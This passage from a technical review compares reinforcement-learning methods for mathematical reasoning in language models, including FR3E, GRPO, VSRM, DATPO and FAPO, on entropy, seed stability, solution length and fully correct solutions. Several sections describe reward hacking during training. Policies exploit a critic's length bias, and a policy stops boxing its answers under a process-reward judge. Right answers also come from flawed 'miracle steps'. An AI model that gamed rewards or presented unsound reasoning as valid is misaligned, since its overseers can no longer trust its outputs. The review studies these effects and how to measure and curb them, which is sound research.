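The accuracy curves are more relevant. With Math-7B, the AIME score fluctuated under GRPO++ and rose more steadily under FR3E. For Qwen2.5-7B, Zheng and colleagues also plot the accuracy on each AIME problem during training. Under FR3E, problems moved from low to high accuracy and mostly stayed there, while accuracy was more erratic under GRPO++. Zheng and colleagues conclude that FR3E "locks in" what the model has learned.

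Sampling noise could account for part of this. An AIME score from 30 problems with 32 attempts each has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so two checkpoints of equal quality can easily differ by two points. For a single problem, the standard error is 8.8 points if the policy solves it half the time and 3.9 points if it solves it 95% of the time. A method that reliably solves more problems will therefore look steadier even if its updates are just as noisy. Zheng and colleagues don't quantify the swings, and they compare single runs, so it's unclear whether another seed would produce similar curves.

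### A dense reward that raised entropy and lowered accuracy

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, rising entropy accompanied a clear failure. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems for 32 updates. The trainer cut each solution into six segments and estimated each segment's credit, the change in value across it, using four continuations per cut. It then centred the credits within the solution, rescaled them, multiplied them by a fixed weight and added them to GRPO's advantage.

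With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy was within three points of outcome-only training over 14 seeds. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower over eight seeds, and every run ended below its starting accuracy. Singh and colleagues also tracked some of these runs on a fixed set of 100 problems. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58 nats at the high weight but stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 at a low weight. At the high weight, drift from the starting model was also about 30 times as large, and greedy accuracy (always choosing the most likely next token) fell from 25% to 12%.

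The credit still pointed in the right direction. Singh and colleagues compared its update with a reference estimated from separate continuations, ignoring the part that could have come from reweighting whole solutions. The agreement never fell below 0.969, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The credit and the reference came from the same kind of short continuations, so this check would miss errors they share. Even a correct direction can harm the policy, because it is only reliable for a small step and a large one can overshoot.

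A control experiment supports this explanation. Singh and colleagues shuffled the credits within each solution, which kept their sizes but put them on the wrong segments. At a weight of 4, accuracy fell by 5.2 points with the real credits and rose by 2.2 points with the shuffled ones, averaged over the same five seeds. The real credits keep pushing the same way, while shuffled ones push in random directions and largely cancel out. The updates may also have differed in size, so the control isn't conclusive.

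Wrong signs seem less dangerous than Teng and colleagues suggest. They attribute the instability of sampled credit to early tokens whose credit has the wrong sign. In their simulation of eight prefixes with similar success rates, even 512 continuations per prefix gave less than a 50% chance of getting all eight signs right. But this test counts a single wrong sign as a failure, and credits near zero, which barely affect the update, are the most likely to have the wrong sign. In a related set of runs with four continuations per cut, Singh and colleagues found that the randomness of the continuations contributed only 4% of the update's average squared size.

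### Telling exploration from breakdown

Higher entropy can mean that the policy spreads probability over more good alternatives or that it gives good steps less probability overall. Greedy accuracy helps to distinguish the two. Accuracy on sampled solutions can fall just because the policy samples its second or third most probable token more often. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a fall in greedy accuracy means that the most probable tokens have got worse, as happened in Singh and colleagues' runs.

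If the extra entropy is useful, pass@k should also rise, because a more varied set of solutions is more likely to include a correct one. A trainer can test this directly by restarting from the newly uncertain positions and checking whether the alternatives reach correct answers. Drift is a useful but ambiguous warning sign, because a policy has to change to learn. Failed runs can also produce text that looks normal. In the failed high-weight runs, solution length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs, and garbled output became no more common.

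FR3E's late rise in entropy on Math-7B was not a breakdown, judged by its scores under greedy decoding. Zheng and colleagues used greedy decoding on seven of their eight benchmarks, and FR3E beat the baseline on six and lost by 0.1 points on the other. Testing whether the extra entropy helped would require a run with the same forks but lower entropy.

### Agreement between seeds

Singh and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B with nine weights. They counted a run as collapsed if its final accuracy was at least 15 points below its peak. They chose this threshold after seeing how much the outcome-only runs varied. The gains are in percentage points of greedy accuracy.

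| Weight of step credit | Runs | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome-only) | 5 | 20.9 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.8 | 22.0 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | −6.3 | 17.8 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 15.7 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 16 | 5 | 14.4 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 24 | 5 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 2 |

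No weight on the intermediate feedback beat outcome-only training on average, and most weights made the results vary more between seeds. One run at a weight of 5 peaked at 46% accuracy and ended at zero, and one at a weight of 8 fell from 43% to zero. But no runs collapsed at weights of 12 and 16, so five runs per weight are too few to tell which weights are safe. Three are even less reliable, since the mean gain at a weight of 5 was positive after three seeds but negative after five.

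Outcome-only training can be fairly repeatable. *InftyThink+* (2026), a study of very long reasoning, repeated one such run three times with identical settings on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward, loss and entropy curves agreed closely, but accuracy varied moderately.

Reports on tree training rarely include repeated runs. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an exception. It repeats its comparison with five training seeds, but for agents that act over many turns. Its closest baseline, TreePO, uses the same sampled tree and the same credits, so the comparison tests what the new method adds to a tree and can't show whether trees make training steadier.

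### The rest of the training recipe

Other parts of the training recipe can matter more than the feedback. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* normally combines its forks with clip-higher, dynamic sampling and a loss averaged over all tokens. One OLMo-3-7B run kept the tree and the fork rule but used standard GRPO, with symmetric clipping and a loss averaged within each solution first. Average accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.3% to 15.2%, a drop about twice as large as the probe's gain over midpoint forks. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 15.2% to 4.6%, and the best checkpoint came at step 60 instead of step 260. The early peak would fit entropy collapse, since symmetric clipping holds back rare tokens, but the run changed clipping and averaging together, so clipping may not be the only cause.

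Choosing better places to fork did not make accuracy noticeably steadier between checkpoints. The researchers measured the accuracy gap between each benchmark's best checkpoint and the one at a fixed step, which grows if accuracy swings or declines late in training. The gap averaged 1.71 points for the belief-shift rules and 1.98 for the midpoint and entropy rules. All of these runs used trees, so the comparison doesn't cover training without intermediate feedback.

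In this study, dividing a segment's credit among smaller pieces stalled early training on the models without instruction training, so the researchers kept one credit per segment for those models. A software problem also disrupted training on Nemotron-9B. The researchers first ran the short answer probes alongside ordinary text generation, and the solutions became drastically shorter within about 60 steps. An otherwise identical run without probes did not have this problem, so they moved the probes to a separate copy of the model.

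Teng and colleagues' method was also sensitive to a seemingly small change in where it cuts solutions. It normally cuts at a random point between a sixth and a half of the typical solution length. Alternating between those two endpoints instead lowered accuracy on MATH from 80.8% to 67.3%.

Whether training collapses can depend on how the trainer uses a judge's scores. In a pilot with three seeds, Singh and colleagues tested two uses of a fixed process reward model as the judge. When its scores served as rewards, the policy almost stopped putting its answers in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for outcome-only training. Adding the verifier's reward did not prevent this. When the judge's scores only supplied the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the final reward, accuracy matched outcome-only training. A baseline that depends only on the preceding text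 changes the noise in the update but not its average direction, so training does not reward the policy for exploiting the judge's scores.

Outcome-only training can drift in a similar way if the verifier is too lenient. Singh and colleagues' default verifier accepted the last number in a solution when there was no boxed answer. With Qwen3-0.6B and a doubled learning rate, the model had drifted away from boxing its answers by the last evaluation in 5 of 24 outcome-only runs. This happened in none of the 24 runs with a verifier that accepted only boxed answers.

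## Does it make solutions longer or shorter?

Zheng and colleagues found that FR3E made solutions longer. Several other methods that score intermediate steps made solutions much shorter. Length also changes when training rewards only final answers, so that kind of training is the baseline for both results.

### What moves length under outcome-only training

Longer reasoning sometimes works better. If a model is more likely to succeed when it checks its work, rewarding correct answers makes it check more often, which makes its solutions longer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that solutions grew steadily longer during training and links this to the model's growing ability to solve hard problems.

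Solutions can also get shorter during training, as the median did with both Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). One possible cause is a length limit, because a solution that hits the limit before stating its answer usually gets no reward. When Singh and colleagues set a limit of 380 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B hit it in 73% of its first solutions. Outcome-only training reduced this share to about 22%, so the policy learned, in part, to finish within the limit.

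Some growth in length seems to serve no purpose. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of training at trillion-parameter scale, found that solutions kept getting longer even for simple problems that the model solved on its first attempt. The study calls this length inertia. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average length but brought little extra reward. Length also grew rapidly while the reward stagnated when the format rule only required the model to begin with a certain tag. A stricter rule, which required the text to stop after the closing tag, prevented this growth.

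### How GRPO's averaging favours long failures

GRPO itself has a length bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced it to GRPO averaging over the tokens of each solution before averaging over solutions, which divides each token's credit by the length of its solution.

Suppose the policy has made a fatal mistake and can either state its wrong answer now or keep checking in vain. The first choice gives a solution of 1,000 tokens and the second one of 4,000. With the advantages from the earlier group of eight, each token gets the following credit, shown next to two right solutions of the same lengths:

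| Length of solution | Credit per token if wrong | Credit per token if right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | +0.00173 |
| 4,000 tokens | −0.00014 | +0.00043 |

GRPO penalizes stopping four times as heavily as continuing at the token where the two wrong solutions diverge. The policy therefore learns to continue there, even though both choices lead to a wrong answer. Where the two correct solutions diverge, it learns to stop early.

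Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Stopping and continuing then get the same penalty, so training favors neither. In their experiments, this kept wrong solutions from growing longer and longer, and it did not lower accuracy. They found the same division by length in several public implementations of PPO, some of them older than GRPO.

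The effect on average length may be small. Advantages in a group add up to zero (with two right solutions and six wrong ones, 2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58), so the pull towards short right solutions roughly balances the pull towards long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the bias is minor in GRPO but stronger in GSPO. GSPO clips far more tokens, which could make the two pulls unequal.

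Direct evidence is limited. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong solutions than when it trained only on right ones. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 GSM8K problems after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212. With only 100 problems, there are few wrong answers to measure, so the 5% increase could be chance. The bias also doesn't explain length inertia, since the bias should shorten solutions to problems the model already solves.

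### FR3E's longer solutions

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average solution length rose steadily under FR3E but stayed fairly flat under GRPO++. Zheng and colleagues suggest that FR3E supports longer reasoning. They also plot length for Qwen2.5-7B and 32B but discuss only Math-7B, the model that gained least from FR3E. FR3E didn't raise Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, so the extra text didn't help there.

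Math-7B also reached its maximum length early in training. After that, the average could still rise because shorter solutions got longer or because more solutions reached the limit. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many reached it. They also don't specify whether the length of a continuation includes the prefix before its fork. If it doesn't, the average would rise whenever forks moved closer to the start, even if complete solutions stayed the same length.

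The averaging rule is another possible cause. FR3E averages over all tokens in the batch, which avoids GRPO's length bias. If GRPO++ used GRPO's original averaging, that would have kept its correct solutions short.

FR3E's credit rule could also favour detours. Every token of a successful continuation gets the same credit, including any digression before the answer, and the formula doesn't penalise length. The scaling factor could add to this effect. In the earlier example, the policy got about eight times as much credit for recovering from a bad position as for finishing from a good one, and recovering usually takes more words. Zheng and colleagues report no run without the factor, so this explanation is untested. But margin-guided credit, which also favours uncertain tokens in correct solutions, produced answers two to three times as long as GRPO's.

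Zheng and colleagues describe FR3E's solutions as longer and "more coherent", but they give no measure of coherence. They could have counted repetitions and contradictions, or asked readers to compare solutions without knowing which method produced them.

### Rewards for steps that raise accuracy

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces VSRM, a method meant to shorten solutions by rewarding only useful steps. VSRM cuts the reasoning at sentences containing words such as "wait", "so" or "however". At each cut, the trainer adds the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer from what it has written so far. The trainer samples several answers this way and calculates the share that are right. A step's reward is the change in this share.

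A step that doesn't change accuracy earns no reward, however long it is. Yue and colleagues found that most steps are like this, which leaves the policy with little feedback, so they added a look-ahead rule that gives such a step a discounted share of the next large change. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.25 for two steps, jumps to 1 at the third and stays there for a fourth. With a discount of one half per step, the rewards are +0.19, +0.38, +0.75 and 0. The fourth step, perhaps a needless check, still earns no reward because no large change follows it.

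They tested VSRM with PPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which tends to write long solutions. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Tokens per solution | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,127 | 45.7 |
| PPO, final answer only | 7,675 | 46.0 |
| PPO with step rewards, no look-ahead | 5,820 | 45.5 |
| PPO with step rewards and look-ahead | 4,502 | 46.2 |
| The same with a length penalty | 5,004 | 45.3 |

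VSRM halved solution length without lowering average accuracy. Adding an explicit length penalty did not help, and Yue and colleagues think it interfered with the step rewards. With DeepScaleR, a model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning, VSRM shortened solutions by 28% and average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 53.2%.

Yue and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to look for ineffective steps in 500 solutions to MATH problems. It found them in 312 solutions from the smaller model before training and in 126 afterwards. Shorter length alone would explain some of this drop, since a shorter solution has fewer steps that could be ineffective.

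It is less obvious why zero reward for idle steps should make solutions shorter. Without the look-ahead rule, the rewards add up to the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy, so padding doesn't change the total. Solutions may get shorter because of the length limit, which was much lower in training than the 20,000 tokens allowed in testing. PPO with final rewards alone also shortened solutions, by 16%. Step rewards could strengthen this effect because they don't reinforce idle text that happens to appear in correct solutions.

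Solutions were shorter with the look-ahead rule than without it. The rule could have encouraged padding, because idle steps placed before a breakthrough receive some of the credit for it, but the policy doesn't seem to have exploited this.

### Branching with a preference for short endings

Zhao and colleagues, who chose forks by semantic entropy, tested credit by changes in value both alone and with an added preference for short reasoning. To add the preference, the trainer finds the shortest right solution in the tree. For every other right solution, it finds the point where the two part and compares the lengths of their endings. A positive credit after that point becomes

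new credit = credit × (length of the shortest solution's ending ÷ length of this ending)^α

If the endings have 300 and 600 tokens, a credit of +0.40 in the longer one falls to +0.20 with α = 1 and to +0.10 with α = 2. Positive credits never become negative, but negative credits in the longer ending become more negative. Credits in wrong solutions do not change.

The results are averages over four benchmarks, with pass@8 in percent:

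| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, pass@8 | Llama-3.2-3B, tokens | Qwen3-8B, pass@8 | Qwen3-8B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.8 | 789 | 34.8 | 933 |
| GRPO | 28.4 | 805 | 49.6 | 907 |
| Dr. GRPO | 28.6 | 795 | 51.0 | 931 |
| Branching, no preference | 31.0 | 733 | 55.2 | 907 |
| Branching, α = 1 | 31.7 | 702 | 55.8 | 904 |
| Branching, α = 10 | 29.1 | 634 | 54.3 | 860 |

Without the preference, branching gave solutions 9% shorter than GRPO's with Llama but no shorter with Qwen. This fits the argument that assigning credit by changes in value does not by itself favour short solutions. A strong preference shortened them with both models but lowered pass@8 by one to two points. Branching therefore doesn't always make solutions longer, although it did with FR3E on Math-7B. Zhao and colleagues ran FR3E as a baseline but don't report its solution lengths, so their results can't confirm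 that increase.

Mean solution length differed by only 1% to 3% between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and GRPO's solutions were longer with one model but shorter with the other. GRPO's averaging therefore had little effect on mean length here, although correct solutions could have become shorter and wrong ones longer without changing the mean much.

### Critics and length

A critic can shorten solutions without any continuations. Singh and colleagues trained a small critic on the policy's internal activity and gave each segment the change in predicted value as extra credit. Compared with outcome-only training, this temporal-difference method left accuracy about the same and shortened solutions by 16% across three Qwen3 models (95% confidence interval 6% to 24%) and by 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B (1% to 6%).

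Length limits may also explain the shortening. Near a limit, even harmless filler lowers the chance of finishing, so a good critic assigns it negative credit. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, 18.7% of solutions hit the limit with the critic and 22.4% without it. Singh and colleagues did not test whether the shortening disappears with a much higher limit.

A critic can also score solutions lower just for being long. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined a critic's scores for 16,384 solutions. The average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest right solutions to 0.61 for the longest ones below the length limit. Among wrong solutions, it fell from 0.37 to 0.17. Harder problems could explain some of this, but scores also fell with length among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome (correlation −0.43).

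The study then used the scores as the reward and removed the length bias to different degrees. With no correction, solutions became 35% shorter. As the correction increased, the change in length became −4%, +13% and then +34%. These changes in length did not make solutions correct more often. The policy was exploiting the remaining relation between length and reward. This is the clearest evidence that the reward can determine whether solutions get longer or shorter, because the study reversed the direction by changing only the correction.

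### What to measure alongside length

Comparing long and short solutions across different problems is misleading, because hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. In *Unlocking the Critic*, accuracy fell from 92% among the shortest tenth of solutions to 14% among those at the length limit, but this doesn't mean cutting the long ones would have made them right. Comparing solutions to the same problems is more informative, with average lengths reported separately for right and wrong solutions, along with how many hit the limit. If only wrong solutions get longer, the policy is probably wasting tokens.

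Words such as "wait" are no better as a sign of good reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for R1-Zero, already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its solutions with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect more on problems it finds difficult. A direct test would restart the policy before and after a reflection and compare how often it succeeds from each point.

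The shortest correct solution found for each problem gives some idea of how much text the model needs. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked this length over about 55 training steps. Averaged over problems, it fell from about 5,500 to 1,000 tokens, while the average length of all solutions fell only from about 8,000 to 6,300. But the shortest length found so far can only fall as the policy takes more samples, and the shortest solution may be a lucky guess rather than a concise argument. The gap between the two lengths therefore overstates how much the model could shorten its solutions while remaining reliable.

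Testing accuracy at several token limits would help show whether a gain comes from better reasoning or more concise reasoning. The tree version of Segment Policy Optimization, for example, lost almost all of its lead over GRPO when the limit rose from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. No comparable test exists for FR3E, so it isn't known how much of its gain over GRPO++ would remain if both had the same token limit.

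## Does it raise the rate of fully correct solutions?

Zheng and colleagues report that FR3E raises the proportion of "fully correct trajectories", a phrase that could mean three things. Suppose a policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, 14 of them reach the right answer, and ten of those 14 contain no wrong step. Then 88% of the solutions are fully correct if the phrase refers to the final answer, and 63% are if it refers to every step of the reasoning. The phrase could also mean that every solution to the problem is right, which Zheng and colleagues call "All-Right", and in that case this problem wouldn't count.

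### FR3E's all-right and all-wrong sets

In their evidence, "fully correct" means that every continuation on a problem was right. During training, they counted these all-right problems and the all-wrong ones, where every continuation was wrong. All-right problems became more common and all-wrong problems rarer with all three Qwen2.5 models. The 32B model ended with the most all-right problems and the fewest all-wrong ones, while Math-7B improved only moderately.

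These counts come from FR3E's exploration phase, which the baseline, GRPO++, doesn't have, so they don't compare the two methods. Zheng and colleagues compare the counts only across models and stages of training. Any method that raises accuracy during training would probably show the same trend.

A count from ordinary GRPO++ solutions wouldn't be comparable either, because FR3E's continuations share openings. Suppose half of the policy's openings always lead to a right answer and the other half never do. Sixteen separate solutions would all be right about once in 65,000 problems, but sixteen continuations of a single opening would all be right half the time. All-right sets would also become more common if the forks moved later, because almost every continuation from near the end of a correct solution succeeds.

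The measure also magnifies small gains. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the probability that 16 independent solutions are all right is p^16, which is 3% when p is 0.80, 19% when it is 0.90 and 72% when it is 0.98. The measure can rise even when average accuracy doesn't. A policy that solves every problem 90% of the time gets all 16 solutions right on 19% of problems, while one that always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth does so on 90%.

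Zheng and colleagues interpret the growing gap between the two counts as a sign that FR3E accumulates reliable positive signals. But every answer in an all-right set gets the same reward, so these sets are evidence of earlier learning and contribute nothing to the current update.

### Does consistency cost breadth?

All-right sets reflect how reliable a policy is on problems it usually solves, while pass@k is most sensitive to changes on problems it rarely solves. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.02 to 0.10 raises pass@16 from 28% to 81%, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 barely changes pass@16. A policy could therefore become more consistent on problems it usually solves while losing its rare successes on hard ones.

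In experiments by Yeo and colleagues, GRPO raised the single-answer accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base but lowered its average pass@32 from 54.7% to 52.2%. EAPO raised both, with pass@32 reaching about 66%, so finer credit assignment does not have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

The difficulty of the training problems also seems to matter. Yu and colleagues, who developed DATPO, trained nine models with GRPO, using easy, medium or hard problems and groups of 4, 8 or 16 solutions. Larger groups slightly improved single-answer accuracy at every difficulty. They also improved pass@256 after training on hard problems, but lowered it after training on easy ones. Yu and colleagues think extra successes on easy problems make the policy overfit to a few familiar solution patterns.

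DATPO therefore spends more samples on harder problems. The policy first writes a few solutions, and the trainer then increases the number of forks and the number of branches per fork in proportion to the share that failed. With four initial solutions and limits of four forks and four branches, a problem with three correct initial solutions gets 8 finished solutions in total, one with a single correct solution gets 40, and one with none gets 68. The credit for each block of text is the change in value across it. Blocks with positive credit also get a bonus for differing in meaning from their siblings, and this bonus fades to zero during training.

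Yu and colleagues compared DATPO with other methods at a similar number of generated tokens per problem. AttnRL, another tree method, forks at the steps that later text attends to most. The scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with k = 8 on MATH and k = 64 on the others.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, single answer | Qwen2.5-3B, pass@k | Qwen3-4B, single answer | Qwen3-4B, pass@k |
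|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 7.6 | 37.3 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 | 58.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.7 | 48.2 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| TreeRL | 21.7 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 56.7 |
| AttnRL | 21.3 | 53.0 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| DATPO | 22.4 | 54.9 | 31.3 | 60.4 |

DATPO had the best average on both measures with both models. Its lead over GRPO was larger in pass@k (6.7 and 2.1 points) than in single-answer accuracy (1.7 and 1.2). With both models, TreeRL did slightly better than GRPO on single answers but worse on pass@k, so branching alone doesn't seem to preserve breadth.

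These differences come from few problems. Four of the five benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. Across those four, with the 3B model, DATPO's lead over GRPO is about ten problems out of 130, and TreeRL's deficit is about four. Yu and colleagues averaged pass@k over three evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

The diversity bonus involves a small trade-off between single-answer accuracy and pass@8. On MATH with the 3B model, fading the bonus out during training gave 63.5% on single answers and 81.7% on pass@8. Keeping it at full strength throughout raised pass@8 to 82.0% but lowered single-answer accuracy to 61.5%. Without the bonus, the scores were 62.1% and 81.4%.

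### Reasoning errors behind right answers

All of these scores count only final answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) also checked the steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having it imitate human solutions step by step. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers. Both error rates are in percent.

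| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Reward from the reward model | Reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

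Supervising the steps had little effect on the accuracy of final answers but greatly reduced wrong reasoning. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 again, but justified the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

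The size of the effect is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. For the model in the first row, the reasoning error was 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

The last row is surprising because the reward model had learned only from final answers. Even so, its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where they expected wrong steps to rarely lead to right answers.

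### Flawed right answers under RLVR

Recent measurements suggest that right answers often come from solutions with wrong steps. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to check solutions with right answers from three language models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), with Claude as the judge, found it in 26% of such solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These shares are compatible with *EP-GRPO*'s finding that 6.6% of the steps in successful solutions were wrong, because at that rate a five-step solution would contain at least one wrong step 29% of the time if errors were independent.

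The judges may be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many models overemphasize trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. However, people have confirmed that the problem exists. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators examine solutions from a Qwen3-4B policy trained on final answers. They sorted the flaws into six types:

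| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Checking n = 1, 2, 3 and concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the right answer after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
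| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A miracle step is a more serious flaw than an ignored precondition because it replaces the reasoning altogether. To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model partly remembers answers from its original training, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

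Studies disagree about whether RLVR reduces the share of flawed solutions. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. Wen and colleagues trained a 32B model and found that the share with sound reasoning rose throughout training on both easy and hard problems, but on hard problems correct answers increased faster than sound reasoning. The two studies used different models and judges, either of which could explain the disagreement.

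If training raises accuracy, it produces more fully correct solutions even when the share of right answers with flawed steps stays the same. Suppose accuracy doubles from 30% to 60%, and 30% of the solutions with right answers have flawed steps both before and after training. Fully correct solutions then rise from 21% to 42% of all solutions, and those with right answers but flawed steps rise from 9% to 18%. The policy is better at mathematics, but a right answer is no stronger evidence of sound steps than it was before training.

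The improvement may also not extend to the hardest problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. On problems that the policy failed to learn, the reasoning behind its occasional right answers did not improve during training.

### Why continuations do not check the steps

Value-based credit, like step labels made from continuations, depends on whether a step leads to a right answer, not on whether the step is true. The harmless error x = −5 gets zero credit because it doesn't change |x|. An error that the policy usually repairs gets only a small penalty. If the policy recovers 95% of the time with no other loss, a value of 0.80 falls only to 0.76.

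A miracle step can even earn a large credit. Suppose the policy is partway through a confused derivation and would reach the right answer 40% of the time from there. If it then writes the memorized answer, the value rises from 0.4 to 1 and the step gets a credit of +0.60. More accurate value estimates would not help, because this credit is correct by the definition of value.

Scoring steps by their continuations still penalizes flawed steps that lower the chance of success, which probably removes many serious mistakes. But we can't tell from final answers how many remain. Zheng and colleagues conclude from FR3E's accuracy on AIME problems that the policy reliably reasons correctly once it has learned a problem, but that accuracy measures only final answers. DATPO's block credits have the same limitation.

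### Methods that do check them

Checking the steps requires either a judge, such as a process reward model trained on human step labels, or a formal language in which a program can check a proof. Ding and colleagues trained a 4B-parameter judge to find the first error in a solution that reaches the correct answer. Their method, FAPO, then gives a reward of 1 to solutions with a correct answer and sound reasoning, 0 to those with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, and −1 to those with a wrong answer.

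GRPO's comparison within the group makes the penalty depend on how well the policy is doing:

| Group of eight | Credit of a flawed right solution |
|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | +0.30 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | −0.71 |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed, none wrong | −1.73 |

FAPO therefore encourages flawed successes while the policy has little else to learn from and discourages them later. Ding and colleagues had found that penalizing flawed successes like wrong answers from the start slowed early progress. The last row also shows that checking the steps can make a group useful again when all its answers are correct, because its solutions no longer have equal rewards. In training, FAPO lowered the share of flawed solutions and scored higher than the baseline on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at nearly all checkpoints.

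Ye and colleagues use a process reward model only to choose which solutions to train on, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the model's scores. Their method, PROF, samples extra solutions and, among those with right answers, keeps the ones with the highest average step scores. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right-answer solutions removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the filter is fairly weak. It would lower the flawed share of the training solutions from 26% to about 18%.

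Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with a score from 0 to 10, given by a 4B judge using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. Verified pass@k counts a problem as solved only if at least one solution has both a right answer and sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, verified pass@1,024 was 62.6% with this reward and 26.7% with final-answer rewards. Pass@1,024 without the reasoning check was also higher, at about 84% against 58%, so the policy found right answers to more problems as well as writing a larger share of sound solutions. Across all four benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

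Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and judged the final solutions, which could have favoured the new method, though a human check found no such bias. The judge's mistakes matter more at large k, because a problem counts as solved if even one flawed solution passes. If the judge misses one flaw in ten and a problem has ten solutions with the right answer but flawed reasoning, at least one will pass 65% of the time. The same concern applies to Wen and colleagues' results up to k = 1,024, although they checked each solution several times and got a similar result when every check had to agree.

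Artificial problems can avoid such judgments. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) uses logic tasks with known solution steps and counts a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer match. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards logical proofs that pass a check, so a right verdict with a failed proof earns only part of the reward. But the check covers only the submitted proof, not all the reasoning around it.

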